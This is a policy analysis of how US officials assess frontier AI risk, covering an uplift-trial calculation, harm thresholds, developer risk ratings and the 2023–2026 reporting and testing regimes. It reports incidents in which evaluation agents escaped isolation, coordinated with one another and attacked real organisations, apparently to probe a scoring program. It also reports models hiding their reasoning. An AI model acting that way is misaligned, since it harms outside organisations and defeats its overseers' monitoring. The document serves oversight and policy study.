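The following figures are invented, except for the multipliers. Suppose that without AI there would be two serious attempts at a biological attack each year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average. The baseline is then 2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. Most years would have no deaths, because an attack would succeed only about once every 50 years.

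Now suppose that an AI model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4. This was the pooled estimate for a single laboratory task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

| Multiplier from the trial | Expected deaths a year | Change from the baseline of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 14.8 | 5.2 fewer |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 28 | 8 more |
| 2.62 (high end) | 52.4 | 32.4 more |

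The trial is therefore consistent with both no added risk and more than a doubling of risk. An official who quoted only the central estimate would leave out most of what matters to the decision. The interval also accounts for only one source of uncertainty. If the model encouraged a third group to attempt an attack each year, the central estimate would rise from 28 to 42, and the trial provides no evidence about whether that would happen.

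### From one task to a whole attack

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that an attack is a single task. NIST stresses that harm to the public often requires a series of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, each with a 40% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If a model multiplies the chance of success at every step by 1.4, to 56%, the chance of completing all five rises to 5.5%, more than five times the original. If the model helps with only one step, it rises to 1.4%. The same improvement per task can therefore have very different effects on the whole attack, depending on how many steps the model helps with. If the attacker can't obtain an essential material, the chance of success is zero with or without the model.

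Multiplying 40% by 2.62, the top of the interval, gives 105%, which is impossible. A ratio measured on hard tasks cannot apply unchanged to easier ones, which leave less room for improvement.

Real steps are not independent either. Someone who is careful at one step will probably be careful at the next, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. The trial showed no sign of the compounding in the five-step example, but was too small to rule it out.

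The trial also left out some stages of an attack, such as getting materials and spreading the weapon, so officials need other evidence about those.

### How large a harm counts

Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would leave open how much is too much. Existing definitions deal with this in different ways.

| Definition | Size of harm | What the size refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | A single incident |
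| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The harms that the company's capability levels are meant to prevent |
| "Serious risk" in the 2023 US order | No number | Tasks that a model performs well |
| "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | No number | Effects across the EU market or society |
| "Intolerable risk" in the Berkeley proposal | No single number | Severe harm to safety, rights, the economy or social norms |

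California's threshold of 50 deaths applies to a single incident, so it can't be compared with the worked example's highest estimate of 52.4 expected deaths a year, which is an average over many years. Each successful attack in the example kills 1,000 people, which is far above the threshold even at the baseline of 20 expected deaths a year. A model that contributed to 500 separate deaths a year through small frauds and poisonings would never reach the threshold, although its expected harm would be almost ten times the 52.4 estimate.

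A threshold based on severity also does not specify how probable the harm must be. Almost any capable model could contribute to 50 deaths in some imaginable chain of events, so SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". This wording largely takes the place of the numerical probability that an engineering standard would use. Nobody can yet measure such a probability for an AI model with any confidence, so an explicit legal limit, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an incident with 50 deaths, would mostly give false precision.

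The Berkeley researchers mainly avoid the problem by setting their thresholds on capabilities. For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources such as scientific papers and manuals. The improvement must be more than detectable, because a large enough study can detect an effect too small to matter. They give the example of a 10% gain in the accuracy of a plan, which testers might detect but need not treat as significant. For open-weight models, they suggest a stricter limit, perhaps halfway to the skill of a human expert.

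They also suggest that a developer can compare either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold, and should run a larger study if the interval includes the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of success per task, the trial would be inconclusive, because its central estimate of 1.4 is below the threshold and the upper end of its interval, 2.62, is above it.

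Halving a study's uncertainty takes roughly four times as many participants. With about 600 participants and the same central estimate, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.0 to 1.9, and officials could conclude that the effect was probably real but less than a doubling. This assumes that adding participants would reduce all the uncertainty, including the part that comes from having only five tasks. The original trial took a summer, so a larger one might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

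The researchers think no benefit could justify accepting a risk that reaches the intolerable level. This is reasonable when the chance of a pandemic is very high. It is harder to defend when the threshold is a proxy that may be wrong, because a model just above it could still save more lives through medical research than it endangers.

### Developers' risk levels as evidence

Developers make similar judgements about their own models. OpenAI's 2025 framework classes a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first to reach Critical.

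Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

An official should give the most weight to declarations that burden the company making them. When OpenAI rates a model Critical, it takes on extra work and may have to limit sales, so it has a reason not to exaggerate the danger, though a dangerous-sounding rating also advertises a powerful product. A finding that a model has not reached a level deserves more scrutiny, because it lets the company proceed as planned.

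Officials who rely on a company's risk rating also need to know whether the company found the capability or merely could not rule it out. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so the rating did not mean that tests had proved the capability. In August it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which is an even weaker claim.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), explains that the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. Mythos 5 could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one, with no change in its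 capabilities. The revision may be justified, since "significantly help" is vague, but anyone comparing ratings from different years has to check that they use the same threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

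The scores involve subjective judgement, and they measure companies' written commitments as of 2025, not their practice. Still, they give governments a good reason not to adopt a company's level as the official test. A developer's rating is most useful when it prompts an official to ask for the results behind it and rerun some of the tests.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Agents also entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

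SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, the models breached three real organisations, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These incidents provide evidence about the models that simulations don't. Real organisations have real users and sometimes real security staff, so a successful break-in proves that a model can defeat at least some actual defences, and can do so when nobody has asked it to attack that target. A single success shows that the model has this ability, but to estimate a failure rate, investigators would need to know how many similar runs stayed within bounds.

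The target's security also matters. If a health portal has a weak login, a much less capable model might also get in, and the break-in would then be better evidence of the portal's weakness than of the model's capability. Investigators could check by testing an older model on a copy of the portal under the same conditions. If the older model also got in, the incident would be a poor reason to single out the newer one.

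The incidents are damning evidence about how companies ran the models. Isolation failed in the OpenAI case, and monitoring did not stop the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A properly sealed test environment could have prevented the same model from doing the same damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes such measures, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use and safeguards for outside users.

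Designation applies to a model rather than to its developer's procedures. Better sandboxes do not change the model's weights and would not contain a stolen copy. A government should therefore not withdraw a designation just because the developer has improved its procedures. It also should not designate a model only because its developer was careless, since carelessness should be addressed by testing and containment rules that apply to every developer.

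Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a failure that was almost entirely operational. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. iXBT reports that this lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 contractors. An internal setting had disabled both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later used another model to search the raw transcripts. The search flagged 1,197, about nine in every million, and found no clear malicious use.

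This is mildly reassuring about the contractors, whom Anthropic had vetted, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, because people who intend to build a weapon are rare and might not have been among them. It also shows that a safeguard can officially be in place but switched off for most of a year. An official who had given Anthropic full credit for its filters in early 2026 would have underestimated the residual risk on those platforms.

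Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in the August report, but press accounts disagree about which one. SC Media says it was the rating for smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, and gives the cyber incidents as the reason. iXBT says it was the rating for misaligned models in critical situations. The company was right to revise its estimate after the incidents, although it doesn't state what probability either label represents.

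Accidents of this kind also need a different calculation from deliberate attacks. They don't require an attacker, so their expected number depends on how often the model runs. If one run in a million led to a break-in and customers started 10 million runs a year, there would be about ten break-ins a year.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Governments must make some decisions before the evidence is good. The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes, such as the open release of a dangerous model, cannot be undone. A pandemic could also spread before anyone had traced its cause. The Berkeley researchers therefore ask governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err towards safety. Waiting for a large trial also favours the developer, because the model stays on sale while researchers recruit participants.

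The evidence may also get worse. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models at leading companies had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If that is right, a government that waits for clear test results could find them harder to get from future models.

The best argument for waiting is that precaution can also harm people, in ways that are easy to overlook. A hospital that cannot use a restricted model to find its security flaws may suffer an attack that the model would have prevented. Early alarms are also often wrong. NIST warns that inexpensive tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, and the experts and forecasters in the beginners' trial expected participants with AI to do much better than they did. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justified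 restrictions, officials could restrict almost any capable model without ever having to show that they were right.

The amount of evidence officials require before allowing a model's release should depend on how easily they could reverse the decision. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, so limited access for trusted users is a reasonable way to gather evidence before a wider release. For a very capable open-weight model, officials need the evidence before anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

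The type of harm also matters. The Berkeley researchers suggest setting firm limits earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because companies can patch software faster and more cheaply than governments can build physical defences. Executive Order 14409 instead sets a threshold for cyber ability and none for biology. The evidence of dangerous ability is much stronger for cyber, which makes the order's choice easier to justify, although precaution alone would favour starting with biology.

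## How United States findings reached developers from 2023 to 2026

The government has to know that a model exists before officials can judge it a significant risk and tell its developer. In the first American system, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to send information to the government, and a memorandum a year later set out how the government would report its findings to developers.

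### Compulsory reports under the 2023 order

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In the text from the Executive Office of the President, Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. The reports had to cover:

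- current and planned training, and the company's protections against sophisticated attacks on it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve safety

The order required NIST to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication. Section 4.2(a) did not require them to run these tests, so a company that had never looked for a dangerous ability could truthfully report no results, while a more careful competitor might have had alarming results to disclose.

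The word "potential" was necessary because nobody can test a model before training it. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, compute thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²³ operations determined which models the duty covered.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Officials could therefore use these reports to see where the next very large model might come from, even if its developer had said little about its plans.

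Under Section 4.2(a), information went only from developers to the government. Officials did not have to assess the developers' reports or reply to them, and developers did not need approval before releasing a model.

### The proposed Commerce rule

By September 2024, major AI developers and computing providers had sent the Commerce Department their first answers to a mandatory survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports regular by amending its rules on defence industry surveys.

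AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the reporting schedule. Companies training models or acquiring clusters above the thresholds would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter. Those with nothing to report would have had to confirm it, so that the Bureau could tell an inactive company from one that had missed a deadline.

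A developer could start and finish some training runs between two quarterly reports. Under the European Commission's assumptions about speed and efficiency, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The reports would therefore have given officials early warning mainly if they covered the developer's plans, as the 2023 order required.

The Institute for Law & AI contrasted the proposal with companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which let them choose what to share and when. Under the rule, the Bureau would have chosen the questions, and a company that did not comply could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The Institute thought a court challenge unlikely and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

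Commerce had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could therefore order similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### The clause on harm to public safety

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, covered how government findings would reach developers (White House, 2024). Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, the main government contact for AI companies on voluntary safety testing. Under paragraph (e)(iv), if the institute or another agency determined that a dual-use foundation model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", the institute would be the primary point of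 contact for giving the developer the finding and any recommendations for reducing the risk.

Any federal agency could make the finding. The clause did not name a responsible official or require agencies to agree, so the institute might have had to relay a finding that its own staff doubted. In practice, the findings would probably have come from the agencies that the memorandum directed to build up testing. The dates in this table are calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed.

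| Subject of the tests | Agencies responsible | First task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber threats, in classified tests | NSA | Develop rapid tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks, in unclassified tests | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
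| Chemical and biological threats, in classified tests | Department of Energy, Department of Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Develop a roadmap | 22 May 2025 |

Agencies also had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would therefore often have seen the evidence behind the findings it had to deliver.

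The clause set no standard of proof for a finding and required no particular test. The phrase "could be used" set a low threshold. "Significantly" raised it, but the memorandum did not define the word by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The clause also did not require agencies to consider whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so an agency could have made a finding without estimating marginal risk. The clause referred to the model's capabilities and did not mention safeguards, so an agency could have made a finding about a chatbot even if its filters were excellent.

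Such a loose standard would be hard to defend if a finding led to a ban. It is easier to defend for a private warning, because a false alarm would take little more than some of the developer's staff time, while a missed warning could do serious harm.

Under the clause, the developer would receive the finding and any associated recommendations. The clause set no deadline for delivering them and gave the developer no right to see the evidence or respond. This could have been a serious problem for findings based on classified tests. If the NSA found that a model could break into a certain kind of control system, the developer's engineers might not be able to reproduce the problem or check that they had fixed it without knowing which requests had produced the attack.

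The institute's advice was not binding. The memorandum called its testing voluntary, and the clause provided only for recommendations, with no penalty for a developer that ignored them. But the institute had to report to the President at least once a year on its findings, whether it thought mitigation was necessary, and how well any mitigation had worked. A developer that rejected its advice could therefore expect the White House to hear about it. The Department of Energy had a similar duty for nuclear risks, and its reports had to cover any action needed to protect secrets under the Atomic Energy Act. That Act is legally binding, so a developer whose model revealed nuclear weapons secrets could have faced more than a recommendation.

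Having one main contact made sense because a company might otherwise have received conflicting advice from the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, and not known which of them spoke for the government.

### What became of the memorandum

President Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, before any of the deadlines in the table. The memorandum formally remained in effect for another sixteen months, although the order that had defined its central term, "dual-use foundation model", was no longer in force.

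The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum and its associated guidance. Trump signed the new memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He had signed Executive Order 14409 three days earlier.

It is unclear whether any agency ever made a finding under the clause. NIST mentioned none in its May 2026 announcement about its testing work. This is weak evidence that no agency made one, because the clause did not require anyone to publish a finding and a developer would have had little reason to.

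NSPM-11 mainly concerns the AI that the military and intelligence agencies buy and use. Its public text has nothing equivalent to the public-safety clause, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Department. It directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and from "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming, through which agencies could tell a developer about a danger, but the memorandum does not require agencies to do so. It also provides for a classified annex, which may add to these provisions.

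CAISI's role as a point of contact is now based on a direction from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes that role as facilitating testing, joint research and the development of best practices, and does not list delivering other agencies' findings of danger. CAISI can still pass on such findings, but agencies have no published instruction to send them through CAISI.

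### The testing agreements and what they produced

The voluntary agreements have lasted longer than the order and the memorandum. The AI Safety Institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) notes that the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and that the planned research covered both measuring and reducing risks.

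On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

The institute's mission narrowed when its name changed in 2025. Under the 2024 memorandum, its tests could also cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that by 2026 the focus was on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also gives the agreements the new purpose of helping the government understand international competition in AI. The narrower list suits a search for public safety threats fairly well, but it omits loss of human control.

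Specialists from other agencies contribute through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which CAISI convenes. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* says TRAINS itself will evaluate the models. NIST describes a looser arrangement, in which evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the task force. In either case, a biologist at one agency can question another agency's result before it reaches the developer.

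By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were on unreleased models. It is unclear from this total how many different models CAISI tested, how many tests found something dangerous, or how often developers changed a model as a result.

Developers receive findings through this work, as OpenAI did from CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI could choose what to include in its published account. The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, so outsiders do not know whether CAISI must report a danger within a certain time, or whether a developer must delay a release while it considers the report. CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model.

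The government has also objected to a developer's plans without using any published procedure. In spring 2026, the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It cited national security, but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. Only the security concern related to public safety. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could at least have expected a finding about the model's capabilities that was separate from the government's interests as a customer.

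CAISI also has few resources for this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was acting director. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

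Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A developer might take a warning more seriously if the President backed it, but the public would have more reason to doubt an announcement that a model was safe.

### Public findings on DeepSeek and Kimi

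CAISI has no testing agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers of the DeepSeek and Kimi models, but it can test their open-weight models by downloading the weights and running them on its own computers. It can also fine-tune the models to see how easily their safeguards can be removed, without asking the developers for a special version.

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other language models using nine public benchmarks and its own test, PortBench. The public benchmarks covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. PortBench requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI combined the results into an overall ranking.

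Such a ranking helps a government judge how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, or a company choose between models. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model is a danger to the public. A model could rise in the ranking by improving at mathematics while its cyber ability stayed the same. A relative score also can't show whether the best model is dangerous or merely better than the others.

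The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 was closer to a safety finding because it focused on cyber ability. But its main conclusion was again a comparison with the leading American closed models, and a model less capable than those could still break into a poorly defended hospital's computer systems.

Publication is also the only practical way to warn most of the people affected. Moonshot AI could change its next model after reading a critical report, but it could not change the copies of Kimi K3 already in use. The companies running those copies and the people defending vulnerable networks need the information more than Moonshot AI does.

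As a result, the public could read official comparisons of Chinese models, while CAISI shared many of its findings about American models only with their developers. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because a developer needs time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. Once the flaw is fixed, the case for keeping the general finding secret is much weaker.

Even the public reports have become scarcer. The Associated Press reported that in August 2026, members of Congress started asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. Some of CAISI's joint work still appears. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies can use the benchmark to test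 models, but it is not a finding about any of them.

### A clearing house for warnings

The channel in the 2024 memorandum carried findings only as far as the developer. Four months earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a wider system in which a clearing house would also warn the people who might have to defend against a model.

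The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing. In the version adapted for AI, a "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", including government agencies and AI companies, before the information becomes public.

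Agencies could fix weak points in infrastructure or prepare policy, and the developer could restrict the model. Companies that rent out computing power could improve their security and keep records of who used it.

O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a developer discovers before release that its model has a powerful offensive cyber capability, and the government works with the developer to use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the second, improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens, and the government follows developments and gradually prepares countermeasures. The second example is a stronger argument for a clearing house, because the developer can no longer withdraw the tool, and warning only the developer would achieve very little.

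The 2024 memorandum included part of this system: it named a coordinator and directed agencies to share their test results with it. But its public-safety clause gave independent researchers no way to report a danger and did not require the institute to alert hospitals, utilities or sellers of custom DNA. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted Congress to assign the coordinator, which now looks like good advice because presidents created the reporting duty and the point-of-contact clause without Congress, and a later president removed both.

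The proposal depends on finders knowing what to report. Many of the experts the researchers interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Developers worried about liability might then report almost everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened with the CyberTipline, an American reporting system for child sexual abuse material. Others might report too little if they doubted the law would protect them. The researchers recommend a common scheme for describing and ranking reports, but they assume that adequate tests exist and will improve.

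Sharing warnings widely also creates a risk of leaks. A report that explains exactly how a model helps design a pathogen could help an attacker. The coordinator could reduce this risk by giving each defender only what it needs. A DNA seller, for example, could screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences without learning how anyone had got the model to produce them.

Current federal guidance covers a small part of the same problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, including notifying the government. The practices address agents that act without instructions in ways that undermine their operators' controls. They would apply to an agent that broke out of its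 test environment, but not to a model that followed its testers' instructions and gave them very good advice on making a pathogen.

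## The covered frontier model process of 2026

Under the 2024 memorandum, if an agency found a danger in a model, its finding was to be passed to the developer. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on developers to come forward. A company developing a powerful model can ask the government whether it is a covered frontier model. If it is, the company can give officials early access and work with them to choose who gets the model next.

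### Section 3, step by step

The order gave three officials 60 days to build the process: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). In the text published by the Federal Register, the process has these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
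2. They set the threshold on that benchmark above which a model should be a covered frontier model.
3. A developer that wishes to take part contacts the government about a model under development.
4. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.
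5. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order is ambiguous about what the director determines. It tells officials to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a literal reading, the director determines only the threshold, and the order doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O’Brien interpret the order to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The director probably both sets the threshold and applies it, because the order names nobody else to decide on individual models.

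The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which could mean that companies would run the tests themselves. If so, the results would depend partly on how hard each company tried to bring out its models' full capabilities.

The director must consult the named officials about the determination but does not need their agreement. NIST helps design the process, but the director does not have to consult NIST or the Commerce Department about the determination, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, has no guaranteed say in it.

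Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 can be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limit applies only to Section 3, so officials keep the powers other laws give them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they took 60 days instead of 30.

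### What the 30 days count

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a waiting period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, refers to access "for up to 30 days before release".

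Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 March and to the public on 15 April. The government's access could start as early as 30 January and would count as early access until 1 March. Those 30 days are a maximum, so the developer could offer only five. The order has no rule about the six weeks between 1 March and the public release.

The misreading makes the order look stricter than it is, since the order doesn't require developers to delay a public launch. It also obscures the fact that officials can ask a developer to restrict a model to trusted partners for much longer than 30 days without exceeding any limit in the order.

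The window also depends on a planned release to partners. The IAPS commentary points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public gets them, and never release some of them. A developer could still ask the government about such a model, but without a planned release there is no date from which to count back the window. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an OpenAI evaluation, so a model can do damage before any date the order sets.

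BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft of the order gave officials more time, up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, whereas under the draft the consultation went straight to the director of NIST. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was largely the same.

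Thirty days is enough for many automated cyber tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest simulated network took less than a day. Testers also have to check transcripts for cheating and repeat tests with better elicitation, which takes longer. IAPS notes that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 beginners would take far longer than a month.

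### A threshold for cyber ability alone

Section 3 leaves out biology and chemistry, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking could never become a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements with developers.

IAPS's researchers consider the focus on cyber understandable. But they want the government to also assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, so that it does not overlook other dangers until they appear. The stronger evidence for cyber risks justifies starting with them, but not leaving out the others, because the same officials could run biology tests during the same 30 days with little extra burden on the developer.

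### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework was unclassified, but the White House would not release it. According to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a report by the Croatian news site tportal, an official told Axios that "unclassified" did not mean public. The criteria would go only to the developers and researchers who needed them.

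OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft of the framework. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they had apparently not seen the final details when the White House invited them to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta and Nvidia also attended the briefing. The White House said it was working with many more companies than the best-known laboratories, but did not say which.

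Reports about the framework's scope give few details and do not entirely agree. Semafor cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the review would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later in August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models and did not say which companies were taking part. The accounts may differ because the deputy director was describing what the agency would like, while Politico's sources were describing what the framework provides.

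If Politico is right about the exemption for cheaper products, the process could miss distilled copies of expensive models, as the parameter minimum did in 2023. An exemption for foreign models matters less for open-weight ones, because CAISI already tests those on its own. Foreign developers might decline to take part anyway. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's own country.

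Conner's October list of open questions also includes whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that the British agency could still test an OpenAI model with its safeguards off, but they don't show whether American officials had set any conditions.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, more than a month before the framework was due. At the government's request, it released the three models in the series (Sol, Terra and Luna) only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

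Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer". *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, which relays The Information's report on the memo, adds that the discussions involved Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and officials from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Approving each customer is a larger role for the government than the order describes, since the order has developers and officials choose the partners together.

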